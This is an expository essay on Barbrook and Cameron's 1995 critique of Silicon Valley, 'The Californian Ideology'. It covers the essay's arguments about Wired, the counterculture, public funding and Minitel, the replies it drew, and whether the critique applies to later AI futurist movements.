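# The Californian Ideology and AI Futurism: Can a 1995 Critique of Silicon Valley Explain AI Safety?

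## Silicon Valley in 1995 and the AI movements that came later

"The Californian Ideology" is a 1995 essay by two British media scholars, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. They used the phrase for what they saw as the common creed of the technology industry around San Francisco, a mix of counterculture, free-market politics and the belief that technology determines the future. The essay came out that September in *Mute*, a London art and politics magazine, and an academic journal printed a longer version in 1996, according to Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider's *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (2023). The phrase has been a stock term for criticising Silicon Valley ever since. More recently, critics have applied it, or the essay's method, to people who think that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon transform or end human life. AI futurism is an umbrella term for such beliefs, whether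 hopeful or fearful.

### California in the mid-1990s

The main trunk, or backbone, of the American internet was a government project until 1995. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, launched it in 1986 to connect academic researchers to supercomputers. The network linked about 2,000 computers at the start and more than two million by 1993, according to NSF's *Birth of the Commercial Internet*. Private firms were by then building their own networks, and NSF decided to withdraw. It switched off the backbone at midnight on April 30, 1995, as it announced in a press release two weeks later (NSF, 1995). About 16 million people used the internet that year, according to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* (2015). Nearly everyone else had yet to see it, and people who could explain what it meant had an audience.

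Much of the explanation of Silicon Valley came from the magazine *Wired*, which Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe launched in San Francisco in January 1993. Its first managing editor recalls in Battelle Media's *Get Wired* (2025) that it was an instant hit. Its readership was small compared with its reputation. *Future Tense* (1995), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, put *Wired*'s circulation at 110,000 in March 1995 and defended the magazine against an attack in *The New Republic*. It also defended Newt Gingrich against fellow conservatives who disliked his enthusiasm for technology.

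Gingrich, a Republican congressman, had just become Speaker of the House of Representatives. PBS's *Newt Gingrich* describes him as a major force behind the 1994 election, which gave his party its first House majority in forty years. In August 1995 he appeared on the cover of *Wired*. Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, thinks some readers must have found the pairing inexplicable. "We ought to just liberate the market", Gingrich told the magazine that year, and let the technologies sort themselves out for ten or fifteen years before anyone reconsidered regulation. Elon University's archive of early internet predictions records that he made the remark at a summit in Aspen titled "Cyberspace and the American Dream".

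*Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) was a manifesto by the technology analyst Esther Dyson, the conservative writer George Gilder, the physicist George Keyworth and the futurist Alvin Toffler. It opened with the claim that the central event of the century was "the overthrow of matter", meaning that land, labour and raw materials were losing value relative to knowledge. It recommended that government remove barriers to competition and massively deregulate telecommunications and computing. This is close to libertarianism, the view that individual liberty and property need protection from the state and that the state should do very little. Gingrich was libertarian about markets but much less so about morals.

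The guest list at Aspen was an odd mix. Alongside Toffler and computer industry executives were Stewart Brand and John Perry Barlow, two well-known figures from the counterculture. The counterculture was made up of the movements of the 1960s and 1970s that rejected mainstream American life, including the communes, the users of psychedelic drugs and the student radicals of the New Left. Barlow had written lyrics for the Grateful Dead. He once told Barbrook that he had also run an election campaign for Dick Cheney, later a Republican vice president.

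Thirty years earlier, student protesters at Berkeley saw the computer as a symbol of a bureaucracy that treated them as data. When they marched for free speech in the winter of 1964, some of them hung punched computer cards around their necks. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, the historian Fred Turner begins with this scene and asks how people came to celebrate the computer. Smaller and cheaper machines are part of his answer, but he gives more weight to the counterculture having two wings. The New Left organised and marched, while the people he calls the New Communalists gave up on politics and looked to technology and altered consciousness. Between 1967 and 1970, tens of thousands of young Americans left to found communes. Brand published the *Whole Earth Catalog* for them in 1968. It offered fringed deerskin jackets alongside Hewlett-Packard calculators, and printed letters from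 engineers next to reports from rural hippies.

Brand continued to connect these two worlds, bringing them together in 1985 on the WELL, an early online discussion system. Kevin Kelly, who had edited a magazine that grew out of the *Catalog*, became executive editor of *Wired*. By the 1990s the network reached into the Defense Department, Congress and Shell Oil. Turner therefore finds the association between hippies and Gingrich Republicans less strange than it looks, since both thought poorly of traditional government and admired new businesses and elites with good tools. Brand's 1995 *Time* essay, *We Owe It All to the Hippies*, credits the counterculture's scorn for central authority with providing the philosophical foundations of both the personal computer and the leaderless internet. Brand had every reason to be generous to his own generation, but the essay is good evidence that at least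 one insider was proud of the mixture that Barbrook and Cameron attacked.

Much of this writing also relied on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to it. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT expected the internet to "flatten organizations, globalize society, decentralize control, and help harmonize people". Turner replies that nothing about a computer network makes these results inevitable. The same machines can tie employees more closely to their firm at the office and turn the living room into a shopping mall at home. A determinist can also be a pessimist who expects technology to ruin the world whatever anyone does.

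### What "ideology" means in the title

In ordinary speech, an ideology is a set of political opinions, usually ones the speaker doesn't share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) lists this sense among half a dozen others and says it is doubtful that the word has any conceptual unity. Barbrook and Cameron had the Marxist tradition in mind. Barbrook told Schneider in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023) that they took their title from *The German Ideology*, a long polemic that Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 and 1846 but did not live to see published.

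These Germans were the Young Hegelians, a circle of philosophers who thought that false ideas, especially religious ones, held people captive and that criticism would free them. In *The German Ideology*, Marx and Engels compared them to a man who believed that people drown only because they are possessed by the idea of gravity, and who spent his life fighting that idea. They complained that none of these philosophers had asked what German philosophy had to do with German conditions. They argued that the philosophers' bold talk repeated the conceptions of the German middle class in philosophical form, and that it flourished in Germany because revolutions in thought made up for the lack of any other kind. They traced the belief that ideas drive history to the "practical position in life" of people whose job was handling ideas.

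An ideology in this sense belongs to a place, a time and a class, and the people who hold it usually take it for plain truth. Ideology critique explains a set of beliefs by the social position they come from and the interests they serve, usually to weaken their hold. Barbrook explained his title to Schneider by comparison with Marx and Engels, who he said did not mean that every German was a Young Hegelian, only that this form of politics could have appeared in no other country at the time. Similarly, he said, the mix of hippies and free-market economics could have happened only in California in the 1990s, and certainly not in Boston. The class consisted of well-paid technical workers and designers, somewhere between employees and small proprietors, and the ideology served to "mobilize" them behind big capital.

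Treating a view as ideology rather than political opinion changes how one argues against it. Suppose a programmer in 1995 says that the government should leave the internet alone. Someone who treats this as an opinion will answer with counterarguments, perhaps about monopolies or the public money that built the network. A critic of ideology will ask why the view seems obvious to a contract programmer in Palo Alto but peculiar to a nurse in Fresno, and who profits when the programmer acts on it.

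Answering the critic's questions does not settle whether the programmer is right. In *Theories of Ideology*, Buchanan and Levinson (2025) describe three objections to beliefs that the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished: people formed the beliefs in an unreliable way, the beliefs do harm by supporting an unjust order, or their origin is itself a reason to drop them. The objection from origins is weak on its own. Insurers profit from the belief that houses burn down, for example, but the belief is still true. To show that a belief is false as well as convenient, a critic needs some evidence that self-interest has distorted the holder's judgement, or evidence about the subject of the belief itself.

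Critics of an ideology have social positions too. Buchanan and Levinson ask how someone who lives in a society can be sure of seeing through its ideology when the neighbours cannot, and they find the usual replies unsatisfactory. Barbrook is frank about his own position. He says the essay was partly a rather shameless attempt to recruit students for a master's degree that he and Cameron were setting up in London.

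He also holds, with Marx, that ideology is an effect of economic life and has little power to shape it. On this view, exposing the Californian Ideology will not end it; it will end when the conditions that produced it do. In 2023 he thought those conditions still existed. Developing apps had become routine work, but crypto and AI had opened a new area where hippie anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs could mix, and there, he said, the ideology "reproduces itself again". This is in tension with his remark that it could have happened only in 1990s California. If a belief system belongs to a place, a time and a class, anyone who finds it again decades later has to show that the same conditions, or similar enough ones, are still present.

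### The groups that came later

Critics have since applied the diagnosis to several groups, which overlap so much that one person may have belonged to three or four of them.

The Extropians were a libertarian group that formed in California in the late 1980s around the British philosopher Max More. They were transhumanists who wanted people to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death, and they were almost entirely optimistic about the future. *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) names no other group discussed in this section. It mentions in passing that European artists and academics were imitating the philosophers of the "Extropian cult".

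Singularitarians expect greater-than-human intelligence to emerge, and usually want to help create it. The name comes from "the singularity", the point after which such an intelligence would make the future impossible to predict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known optimist about it, while the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea in 1993, thought human extinction was one possible outcome.

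The rationalists are the community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, which opened in 2009. They set out to correct common errors of reasoning, and many became convinced that a superhuman AI would by default destroy humanity. Yudkowsky was an eager singularitarian in his youth and is now among the most fearful people in the debate. Other rationalists are fearful too, but also expect enormous benefits if somebody manages to build AI safely.

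Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It took shape in the late 2000s, with Oxford as one of its main centres. Much of its early money went to global health, and a member who gives only to malaria charities may have no view about AI. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who believe that effects on the far future should be a major consideration, or the main one, in what we do now. Longtermists tend to be hopeful because they think the future could contain a vast number of good lives. For the same reason, they fear existential risks, which are risks of killing everyone or permanently destroying most of humanity's potential.

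The AI safety movement consists of researchers, campaigners and funders who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. They disagree about how to do this. Some work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, often hoping that AI will bring cures and abundance if the work goes well, while others want those companies to stop building them. Many, though by no means all, came from the rationalist or effective altruist movements.

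Accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible and with little regulation. They are hopeful about the technology but fear the people who would slow it down. The investor Marc Andreessen, who speaks for many of them, is unusual in accepting the label "Californian ideology", which Barbrook and Cameron meant as an accusation. Schneider quotes him as saying that the ideology was "real and correct".

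A critic hardly has to argue that the name applies to Andreessen, but applying it to the other groups is harder. Barbrook and Cameron mocked a utopia in which "everybody will be both hip and rich", and a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone promises no such future. Schneider nonetheless counts the AI companies' talk of "paradise or cataclysm" as part of the ideology's return, as if the two forecasts belonged to one outlook. Barbrook and Cameron wrote their essay against people who promised that technology would free everyone, but critics now use it against people who say that technology may kill everyone, including some who are trying to prevent that.

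## What Barbrook and Cameron argued

Barbrook and Cameron published two versions of their essay, with slightly different arguments. The first, in *Mute*, is a short polemic, well under half the length of the second, in the journal *Science as Culture*. For the journal they added footnotes, a history of the 1960s and a long account of what Europe should do instead, and they cut some of the ruder lines. A draft of the longer version also circulated on Nettime, a mailing list for critics of internet culture. In that draft they called the skilled workers they described "hi-tech artisans", which they changed to "digital artisans" for the journal, but they changed little else.

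Barbrook and Cameron wrote "The Californian Ideology" to expose *Wired* magazine, a narrower target than the title suggests. In the preface to a reprint, Barbrook and Cameron's *The Internet Revolution* (2015), Barbrook recalls that Cameron handed him an issue in the spring of 1995. Cameron was fed up with English people who would never privatise the National Health Service but favoured free markets for the internet. They wrote the essay over a few weeks. Barbrook told Schneider that they were too busy setting up their degree course to do research in California, so they relied on books, magazines and what they could find online. The essay is therefore good evidence of what *Wired* and its favourite authors were publishing, but much weaker evidence of what programmers in Palo Alto believed.

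### The virtual class

The argument starts with software and media companies, which can mechanise or subcontract much of their work but still need people who can invent their products. Because managers could not put these people on an assembly line or replace them with machines, they hired them on fixed-term contracts. Barbrook and Cameron called these workers, along with some entrepreneurs, the "virtual class". They took the term from the theorists Arthur Kroker and Michael Weinstein, whose list of members ranged from cognitive scientists and engineers to video-game developers.

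Members of this class earn well and have a large say in when and where they work, so a programmer might live rather like a hippie while doing the job of a company man. But they work on fixed-term contracts, with no guarantee of another. Barbrook and Cameron compare them with the "labour aristocracy" of the nineteenth century, skilled workers who were better off than the rest but still lived by selling their labour. Members of the new class also have less free time than the hippies had, and many of them look for fulfilment in the job itself.

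They were also heirs to the Californian radicals who had run alternative newspapers, community radio stations and home-brew computer clubs, and whose ideas the industry had since absorbed. This left them with conflicting attitudes. They could not challenge the market they depended on for work, yet they resented anyone in authority who interfered with them. Hostility to the state was compatible with both attitudes. The New Left disliked the government for funding the arms industry, the New Right disliked it for meddling with markets, and someone who disliked the government did not have to choose between these reasons. In the journal, Barbrook and Cameron call this a "mystical resolution" of the class's contradictory attitudes. The resolution is mystical because the programmer's freedom still depends on the next contract.

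In the journal version, Barbrook and Cameron also explain why the radicals' heirs gave up on politics. In May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police to clear protesters from People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 other people needed hospital treatment. According to Barbrook and Cameron, repression and co-option then broke the movement, and its heirs kept the cultural freedoms it had won but dropped the struggle. The heirs came to think that people could be free only by working within the limits of technological progress and the market.

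Turner's history casts doubt on this part of the account. Barbrook told Schneider that he admires Turner for showing that the editors of *Wired* came out of the New Communalists, who were "never on the left". If so, the defeat of the New Left cannot have converted them, though it may have converted some of their readers.

### Agora and marketplace

The same people had also inherited two visions of the future. One came from Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian media theorist who predicted in the 1960s that electronic media would restore the conversation of a small village and bring down both big business and big government. Radicals took from him the hope of an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak without fear of censorship. The original agora was the square where the citizens of a Greek city met and argued. Barbrook and Cameron saw the writer Howard Rheingold as the spokesman for this hope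 in the 1990s. Members of online communities already gave each other information for free, and Rheingold expected the habit to grow into a gift economy that would replace corporations and government.

Barbrook and Cameron attribute the rival picture, of the future as a market, to Gingrich and his advisers Alvin and Heidi Toffler, whose views they accuse *Wired* of reprinting uncritically. In this future everybody trades, and each member of the virtual class has a chance of becoming a successful entrepreneur. They call it the "electronic exchange" in the *Mute* version and the "electronic marketplace" in the journal version. In the journal they also quote the forecast in *Cyberspace and the American Dream* that technology was turning one "natural monopoly" after another into a competitive market. A natural monopoly is an industry, such as a local telephone network, that a single supplier can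 run more cheaply than several.

The two futures conflict, since people give information away in the agora and sell it in the marketplace. Technological determinism allows one person to believe in both. A contract programmer might post free code to a bulletin board in the evenings and hope to take a company public by Christmas. Deciding whether software should be free or for sale would be awkward for her, but if she thinks the network will bring freedom whatever anyone does, she can put off the decision indefinitely.

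Barbrook and Cameron write that the Californian Ideology includes both visions at once, without criticism of either. Their examples don't quite show this, because Rheingold believed in the agora and Gingrich in the marketplace, and neither man is quoted as wanting both. The examples do show that one magazine, *Wired*, accommodated both camps. Even there, someone had noticed the tension, because the magazine titled its August 1995 interview with Gingrich "Friend and Foe".

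In *Mute*, Barbrook and Cameron begin with the political charge that giving libertarianism a "technological proof" let the Californians treat debates about the future as meaningless. They attribute to the Californians the idea that technology and free markets develop by natural laws. Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, they say, thought that the invisible hand of the market and Darwinian evolution were the same thing. On this view, people can't vote to change these laws and a government that defies them only hurts itself, so politics has nothing left to decide. Barbrook and Cameron return to this argument near the end, under the heading "Foreclosing the Future", where they describe the Californians as dreaming of a digital paradise populated by "liberal psychopaths".

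The journal version has no such passage and does not mention psychopaths. In that version, Barbrook and Cameron say that the ideology is cheerful but pessimistic about fundamental social change. They say the hippies had tried to build a different society, while their successors were not even trying to revive the New Deal.

Someone who really thought the market was bound to win would not need to campaign for it, yet Gingrich's circle wrote manifestos and wanted laws repealed. Barbrook and Cameron don't address this. They could answer that talk of inevitability helps a campaign by making opponents look foolish, whether or not the speaker believes it. If so, the talk is poor evidence of what the speaker believes, and a critic also has to look at what the speaker does.

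### Public money, Jefferson and Minitel

Barbrook and Cameron also use history to argue against the free-market story. They write that almost every major technology of the past two centuries needed public money and a good deal of government influence. Their earliest example is the Difference Engine, Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which received a British government grant. The journal text gives the sum as £17,470, which is almost certainly right. *Mute* has £517,470, where the extra digit looks like a misprint. Babbage never finished the machine, which makes it an odd example of what public money can do.

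The later examples, which are stronger, include Colossus, a British codebreaking machine of the Second World War, and EDVAC, an early computer built for the American army. IBM made a programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. By contrast, the German military refused to fund the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse and so, in Barbrook and Cameron's account, lost the chance to build the first electronic computer. (The *Mute* text dates the refusal to the late 1930s, and the journal text dates it to 1941.) Barbrook and Cameron also point out that the internet depended almost completely on the federal government for its first twenty years.

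California itself was another example. Government money paid for its irrigation, highways, schools and universities, and the Pentagon spent billions on Californian planes, missiles, electronics and nuclear bombs. Barbrook and Cameron joke that Americans have always had state planning but prefer to call it the defence budget. They add that when Japanese firms threatened to take over the microchip market, California's libertarian capitalists had no qualms about joining a state-sponsored "cartel". They do not name the cartel, but the description fits Sematech, a consortium that American chip firms formed in 1987 with Pentagon money. Sematech's members shared research, however, and did not fix prices.

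This history shows that entrepreneurs did not build the computer industry by themselves, but it doesn't settle whether the state should keep funding it. A libertarian in 1995 could accept that the federal government had paid for the internet and still welcome NSF's decision to shut down its backbone.

The rebuttal in *Mute* is almost entirely about the state. In the journal, Barbrook and Cameron give more weight to amateurs. Hobbyists who wanted cheap machines of their own invented the personal computer, and students who wanted to play fantasy games wrote one of the first programs for talking online in real time. Barbrook and Cameron conclude that the industry had always been a "mixed economy" of government, companies and amateurs, and that the remaining question was how to mix them. The journal's argument is better because it also explains how people who had worked on these machines without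 pay could see themselves as free of both the state and big business.

Barbrook and Cameron next criticise Thomas Jefferson. The Californians wanted a "Jeffersonian democracy" in cyberspace, with self-reliant citizens and little government. Jefferson, who wrote the Declaration of Independence, owned nearly 200 people. He proposed that every American should have at least fifty acres, so as to depend on nobody, while he lived off the labour of his slaves. Barbrook and Cameron accuse his Californian admirers of the same blindness. The freedom of the virtual class rested on non-union workers in the chip plants and on the people who picked its crops and looked after its children. Telephone companies were already avoiding the poor districts where many of these people lived. Barbrook told Schneider that the mockery of Jefferson was what really annoyed Rheingold and Louis Rossetto, *Wired*'s co-founder.

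In *Mute*, Barbrook and Cameron call the high-tech industries an integral part of a "racist Republican coalition". They are more careful in the journal text, where they write that many Californian ideologues kept some of their hippie ideals but could not bring themselves to take a clear stand against Republican policies. Their comparison of low pay and exclusion from the internet with slavery is still overstated. *Wired* also published concerns about unequal access to information. A 1993 *Wired* article by the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, one of their sources for the Jeffersonian ideal, included a pessimist's forecast that income would divide the population into information "haves and have-nots".

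Barbrook and Cameron cited France as proof that there was an alternative to the Californian model. The state telephone company launched Minitel, a network of simple terminals, in 1981, and gave a free terminal to anyone willing to do without a paper directory. This brought in enough users to attract businesses and community groups, and millions of people were soon booking tickets, flirting and organising politically online. Barbrook and Cameron wanted the European Union to take a similar approach to fibre-optic cable, connecting every citizen at the lowest possible price while leaving plenty of room for private firms and amateurs.

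Minitel refutes the idea that only markets can put ordinary people online. It is less convincing as a model for the future, and Barbrook and Cameron admit in the journal that its technology was "increasingly dated". They also mention Singapore, which weakens the case for the state because the government there was trying to control what people read on the fibre-optic network it was organising. Twenty years later, in the preface to the reprint of their text, Barbrook granted that *Wired*'s most convincing argument was that people were building the internet on the West Coast, which no essay could discredit.

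### The Extropians and the Golem

Artificial intelligence has a small part in Barbrook and Cameron's argument. The *Mute* essay mentions the Extropians and their "post-human" philosophy only in the passing remark about a "cult". Other British writers used the same word. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the London *Observer* that March, described a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" and a charming young man who was considering what sort of body to have once he had uploaded his mind.

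In the journal version, Barbrook and Cameron return to the Extropians, who they write were encouraged by "supposed advances" in artificial intelligence and medicine to fantasise about leaving the human body and becoming living machines. They argue that the hippies had seen self-development as part of freeing everybody, while the virtual class pursued it privately through therapy and exercise, and that the post-human took this private self-improvement to its limit. They compare the Extropians with the very rich characters in William Gibson's science fiction who try to buy their way out of death. Most of the essay is about people who promised freedom to all, but here they forecast a deeper division between people who can afford the new life and everyone else.

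Barbrook and Cameron give little evidence for this passage. They cite the Extropians' own list of frequently asked questions in a footnote but quote nothing from it. They say that the Extropians *believe* social privilege will make them immortal. Critics could reasonably predict that the rich would get such a technology first, but that wouldn't show what the Extropians believe, and a person can hope to live forever without wanting the poor to die.

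The other passage is about artificial intelligence itself and appears in both versions. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that someone, often a rabbi, brings to life as a servant. Barbrook and Cameron see the search for artificial intelligence as a wish for a golem, a strong and loyal slave with skin the colour of earth and insides made of sand. Silicon, the material of computer chips, comes from sand. Rich white Californians, they argue, need darker-skinned people to work in their factories, pick their crops and tend their gardens. A machine would do this work without having a will of its own. In *Mute* they cite the philosopher Hegel for the idea that masters can never escape their dependence on their slaves. In the journal they add that the recent Los Angeles riots had made white Californians afraid that their workers would one day demand their freedom.

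Barbrook and Cameron found an early version of the wish in Jefferson's house at Monticello. Jefferson had invented gadgets for the house, including a "dumb waiter" that delivered food from the kitchen to the dining room. In their reading, the device spared him from facing the people he depended on.

In part of the Golem passage, Barbrook and Cameron attribute work on artificial intelligence to the fears of white Californians. They quote no researcher in support, and people had been working on artificial intelligence for decades in places like Massachusetts and Edinburgh, where those fears would be an unlikely motive. The passage is more plausible as an explanation of why the idea appealed to a wealthy public.

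Barbrook and Cameron also make the economic claim that technology can store or amplify labour but can never remove the need for humans to invent, build and maintain the machines. They conclude that nobody can have slave labour without enslaving somebody. They give no argument for the "never", and people who expect a superhuman AI reject it. But the claim is not needed for their narrower point that somebody has to build today's machines and that buyers prefer not to think about those workers.

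Barbrook and Cameron left out the versions of the legend in which the golem runs wild and its maker has to destroy it. They had human rebels in mind and did not discuss a machine that disobeys, which is the AI safety movement's main worry.

### Six claims

When Barbrook summed up the essay for the reprint of Barbrook and Cameron's text, he named four things it had set out to expose. These were the passing off of free-market politics as hippie counterculture, the story that heroic entrepreneurs alone created the internet, the belief that media technologies rather than people make history, and the cult of Jefferson. That is a fair summary of the quarrel with *Wired*, but it leaves out the virtual class. To find out whether the diagnosis fits anyone else, it helps to divide the argument into six claims. Four of them are beliefs that Barbrook and Cameron attribute to the Californians:

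1. Technology brings liberation.
2. Technology decides the future, and society can only adapt.
3. The state should withdraw and markets should rule.
4. People who believe this are rebels, in the tradition of the counterculture.

The other two are charges against the people who hold those beliefs:

5. They forget the public money and the labour of other people on which their success depends.
6. Their creed serves a skilled, well-paid class and the companies that employ it.

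A critic can check the beliefs against what people write and do, but needs evidence about who paid and who gained to check the charges. A person can also hold one of these beliefs without the rest. The officials behind Minitel, for example, expected a computer network to do people good but did not intend to leave it to the market.

A dispute with *Wired* over universal access shows how the six can work together. Barbrook and Cameron complain in *Mute* that the magazine denounced calls for universal access to the new networks as an obstacle to progress. "Whose progress?", they ask. (The journal text leaves this out.) They do not name the article, but it was probably a 1994 piece by John Browning, a former *Economist* journalist, listed in Elon University's archive as "Universal Service (An Idea Whose Time is Past)". According to the subtitle, universal service was a 1930s solution to a twenty-first-century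 problem of too much bandwidth, not too little.

Universal service was the policy of bringing a telephone to every American home. In the trade press article *Universal service*, Brown (1995) credited the policy with reaching 94% of homes and guaranteeing the industry a market, but Browning wanted to end it.

On Barbrook and Cameron's reading, the writer would argue that the technology will liberate people because bandwidth will be so plentiful that everyone benefits. He would treat the old policy as obsolete, so Congress has nothing to decide. The government can then drop the obligation and let companies compete. He feels like a rebel because he opposes a Depression-era rule and the monopolies that grew up under it. He need not dwell on the fact that the same rule helped build the telephone network his readers dial in on. Those readers, most of whom already have modems, avoid paying for anyone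 else's connection. The argument depends on the promise of abundance, because if there were any doubt about it, dropping the obligation would look like leaving the poor behind.

Browning's title and subtitle support only part of this, chiefly the points about abundance and the verdict of history. The points about rebellion and self-interest come from the critics. It would be unfair to say that Browning forgot the past, because he writes in the passage Brown quotes that the burial should preserve the "many achievements" of universal service.

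*Wired* also printed a reply from Rob Glaser, the founder of the internet company Progressive Networks, titled *Universal Service Does Matter* (1995). Glaser agreed that rigid, centralised schemes would not work on competitive networks. But he wanted universal service in some form, for the same reasons, as Elon University records, that Americans have public schools and federally funded highways. The telephone company U S West and the media company Time Warner needed approval for trials of video on demand in Omaha and the wealthy suburbs of Orlando. Glaser suggested that in return they should help pay for non-profit trials in rural Nebraska and Harlem. He belonged to the virtual class himself, but he wanted the state to demand more from companies in exchange for its approval.

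## Objections to the essay and how its claims have fared

Like Rob Glaser, other members of the virtual class held views that differed from those Barbrook and Cameron attributed to it. Several people in or near the industry answered the essay directly. *Mute* printed the first replies in its next issue, and the argument then moved online. Hepp and colleagues count seven replies in all. If these critics found a real fault in the 1995 account, anyone who applies that account to a later group would repeat it.

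### The replies of 1996

Louis Rossetto, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, called the essay an "utterly laughable Marxist/Fabian kneejerk". (Fabians are British socialists who favour gradual reform by the state.) He also argued that new technology starts out expensive and becomes cheap only if wealthy people buy it quickly. Their money gives manufacturers a reason to make more and better machines until ordinary people can afford one. On this view, the gap in 1995 between the rich, who had modems, and the poor, who did not, was an early stage of a process that ends with modems for everybody.

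Barbrook's own memories partly support Rossetto. In the preface to the reprint of his and Cameron's essay, he recalls seeing Minitel in Paris in 1984 and believing for years afterwards that England would get something similar. British Telecom, which Margaret Thatcher's government privatised that year, preferred to install fast connections for the City of London's financial firms. The English went online anyway because computers and modems kept getting cheaper. But Barbrook also writes that at the start of the 1990s France was the only country where people outside universities had easy access to a computer network. The French telephone company had given the terminals away rather than wait for rich enthusiasts to bring the price down. Early buyers can help spread a technology by making it cheaper, but a company can also spread it by giving the equipment away. Rossetto's argument also doesn't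 refute the history of public funding, since his early adopters were buying access to a network that taxpayers had largely built.

Jeffrey Kaplan, who introduced himself as a "Bay Area counter-culture veteran", objected to the essay's history, writing that technological utopianism was "hardly a defining characteristic" of the counterculture. He also wrote that Barbrook and Cameron were as naive about technology, and as elitist, as the hippie followers of McLuhan whom they criticised. The historian Theodore Roszak's account supports Kaplan, at least on the history. In *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, Roszak (2000) describes people in the counterculture who insisted that they could have the best of both high technology and Haight-Ashbury, San Francisco's hippie district, but he presents them as one puzzling strand of the movement.

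Barbrook and Cameron had conceded some of this in their longer version, where they say that certain hippies rejected scientific progress as a "false God" and wanted to return to nature. Their argument requires only that part of the counterculture embraced technology, which it did. But Kaplan's objection does mean that later critics cannot treat a taste for communal houses or psychedelic drugs as evidence of faith in technology, because many people in the 1960s liked these things without having that faith.

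The Italian writer Franco Berardi objected most to the essay's remedy. He distrusted "talk of a European way" that relied on state intervention, and thought Europe's technological decline showed that Europeans needed a different approach too. Barbrook has since moved slightly toward this view. He told Schneider in 2023 that a Europe-wide Minitel could have set the continent on a different path, but that getting the national telephone monopolies to work together would have been very difficult. This weakens the essay's alternative to California more than its description of California.

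Celia Pearce, a game designer who had been in contact with Cameron, was friendlier. She wrote as a "member of the virtual class" and accepted the basic diagnosis, but she thought the essay made the class's life look too easy. She said people at the front of the digital revolution took "tremendous personal risk". She described them as individualists who nevertheless taught each other whatever they had just learned and ran small firms that needed one another to survive. Barbrook and Cameron had already said that the work was insecure, and they thought this tied programmers to the market. Pearce differed from them mainly in thinking that it also tied programmers to their colleagues.

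Pearce was as harsh as Barbrook and Cameron on the subject of public money. *Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron*, by the student Barcan, reproduces extracts from her reply, including the remark that for every Apple in California there is a Lockheed, the weapons manufacturer. Pearce found a "deep irony" in former anti-war demonstrators building an industry on the shoulders of the military, and she called their silence about it historical myopia.

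Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, another insider and one of the essay's targets, wrote in a 2011 blog post, *The California Ideology*, that he had first thought the ideology "imaginary" but had grown "more sympathetic to its reality". He agreed that people had not fully appreciated the hippie origins of the technology boom. But he used the name for a mixture in which the free market was only one ingredient. His list of what was growing in California runs from venture capital and New Age bodywork to open-source software and "digital socialism".

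### Where *Wired* came from

Fred Turner's distinction between the New Left and the New Communalists, in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), did more to change the historical account than any of the replies to the essay. In the interview *Don't Be Evil* (2017), Turner traces Silicon Valley's belief that technology is always a force for good back to the New Communalists. Stewart Brand's network, which led to *Wired*, also had close ties to the Homebrew Computer Club, where hobbyists worked on the first personal computers.

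Barbrook accepts this. He told Schneider that he and Cameron had generalized broadly, and he added evidence of his own. He said the *Whole Earth Catalog* contained nothing about trade unions or the American war in Vietnam, and very little about feminism.

The correction changes what Barbrook and Cameron had to explain. They described a fusion of New Left and New Right and attributed it to the defeat of the radicals. But the editors of *Wired* had no radical past to give up. Someone who went to a commune in 1968 because she wanted good tools and disliked politicians could welcome deregulated networks in 1995 without changing her mind about much. The apparent fusion of left and right was closer to an alliance between two groups that had long agreed about government.

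This makes class a somewhat smaller part of the explanation. Barbrook and Cameron thought the ideology helped skilled workers reconcile contradictory attitudes, but the communalists had fewer of these to reconcile. They still had some, since a person who has shared everything on a commune may hesitate to charge for software. Readers of *Wired* who had marched with the New Left would also have felt the contradiction more sharply than its editors did.

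In the same interview, Barbrook recalls meeting a man in San Francisco in 1981 who had taken LSD with Steve Jobs when both were young hippies. Some of their circle had since grown rich in Silicon Valley, while others had become schoolteachers or community workers, and by then the two groups were completely divided, politically and culturally. This is one man's account, retold after forty years. But if it is typical, it may be that few hippies converted to free-market views, and that the ones who liked business went into computing while the others went elsewhere.

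Turner's history does not undermine the industry's rebel image. Thomas Streeter reached a compatible conclusion in *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, a study of Brand and of Ted Nelson, the computer visionary who coined "hypertext". Streeter asks why faith in markets came to seem reasonable and "even a little bit thrilling" to so many people. He answers that economics and technology cannot explain it without culture, and says his work confirms and elaborates Barbrook and Cameron's argument. A critic can therefore still argue that free-market politics took its glamour from the counterculture, but it is much harder to argue that the people who adopted those politics had betrayed the left.

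### London's internet pioneers

Barbrook says he and Cameron had only what they could read in London, whereas Turner worked through a large body of historical sources. Barbrook did have some knowledge of America, though. His father taught American politics at Kent University, the sociologist Daniel Bell came to dinner when he visited England, and Barbrook had spent the summer of 1981 in California doing research for his doctorate. When Schneider asked whether the essay had got anything wrong, Barbrook replied, "I don't think so", and allowed only that it had left the importance of the Soviet collapse implicit. That verdict is generous, given that he accepts Turner's account of where *Wired* came from in the same conversation.

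Barbrook says the wish to recruit students was also the reason for "all the inspiring stuff about digital artisans" in the essay's conclusion. The hopeful ending therefore deserves more suspicion than the criticism before it. The course did well for a time, but then students left for what Barbrook calls ludicrously large salaries in the dot-com boom, and the clothing company Benetton hired Cameron for its design college in Italy.

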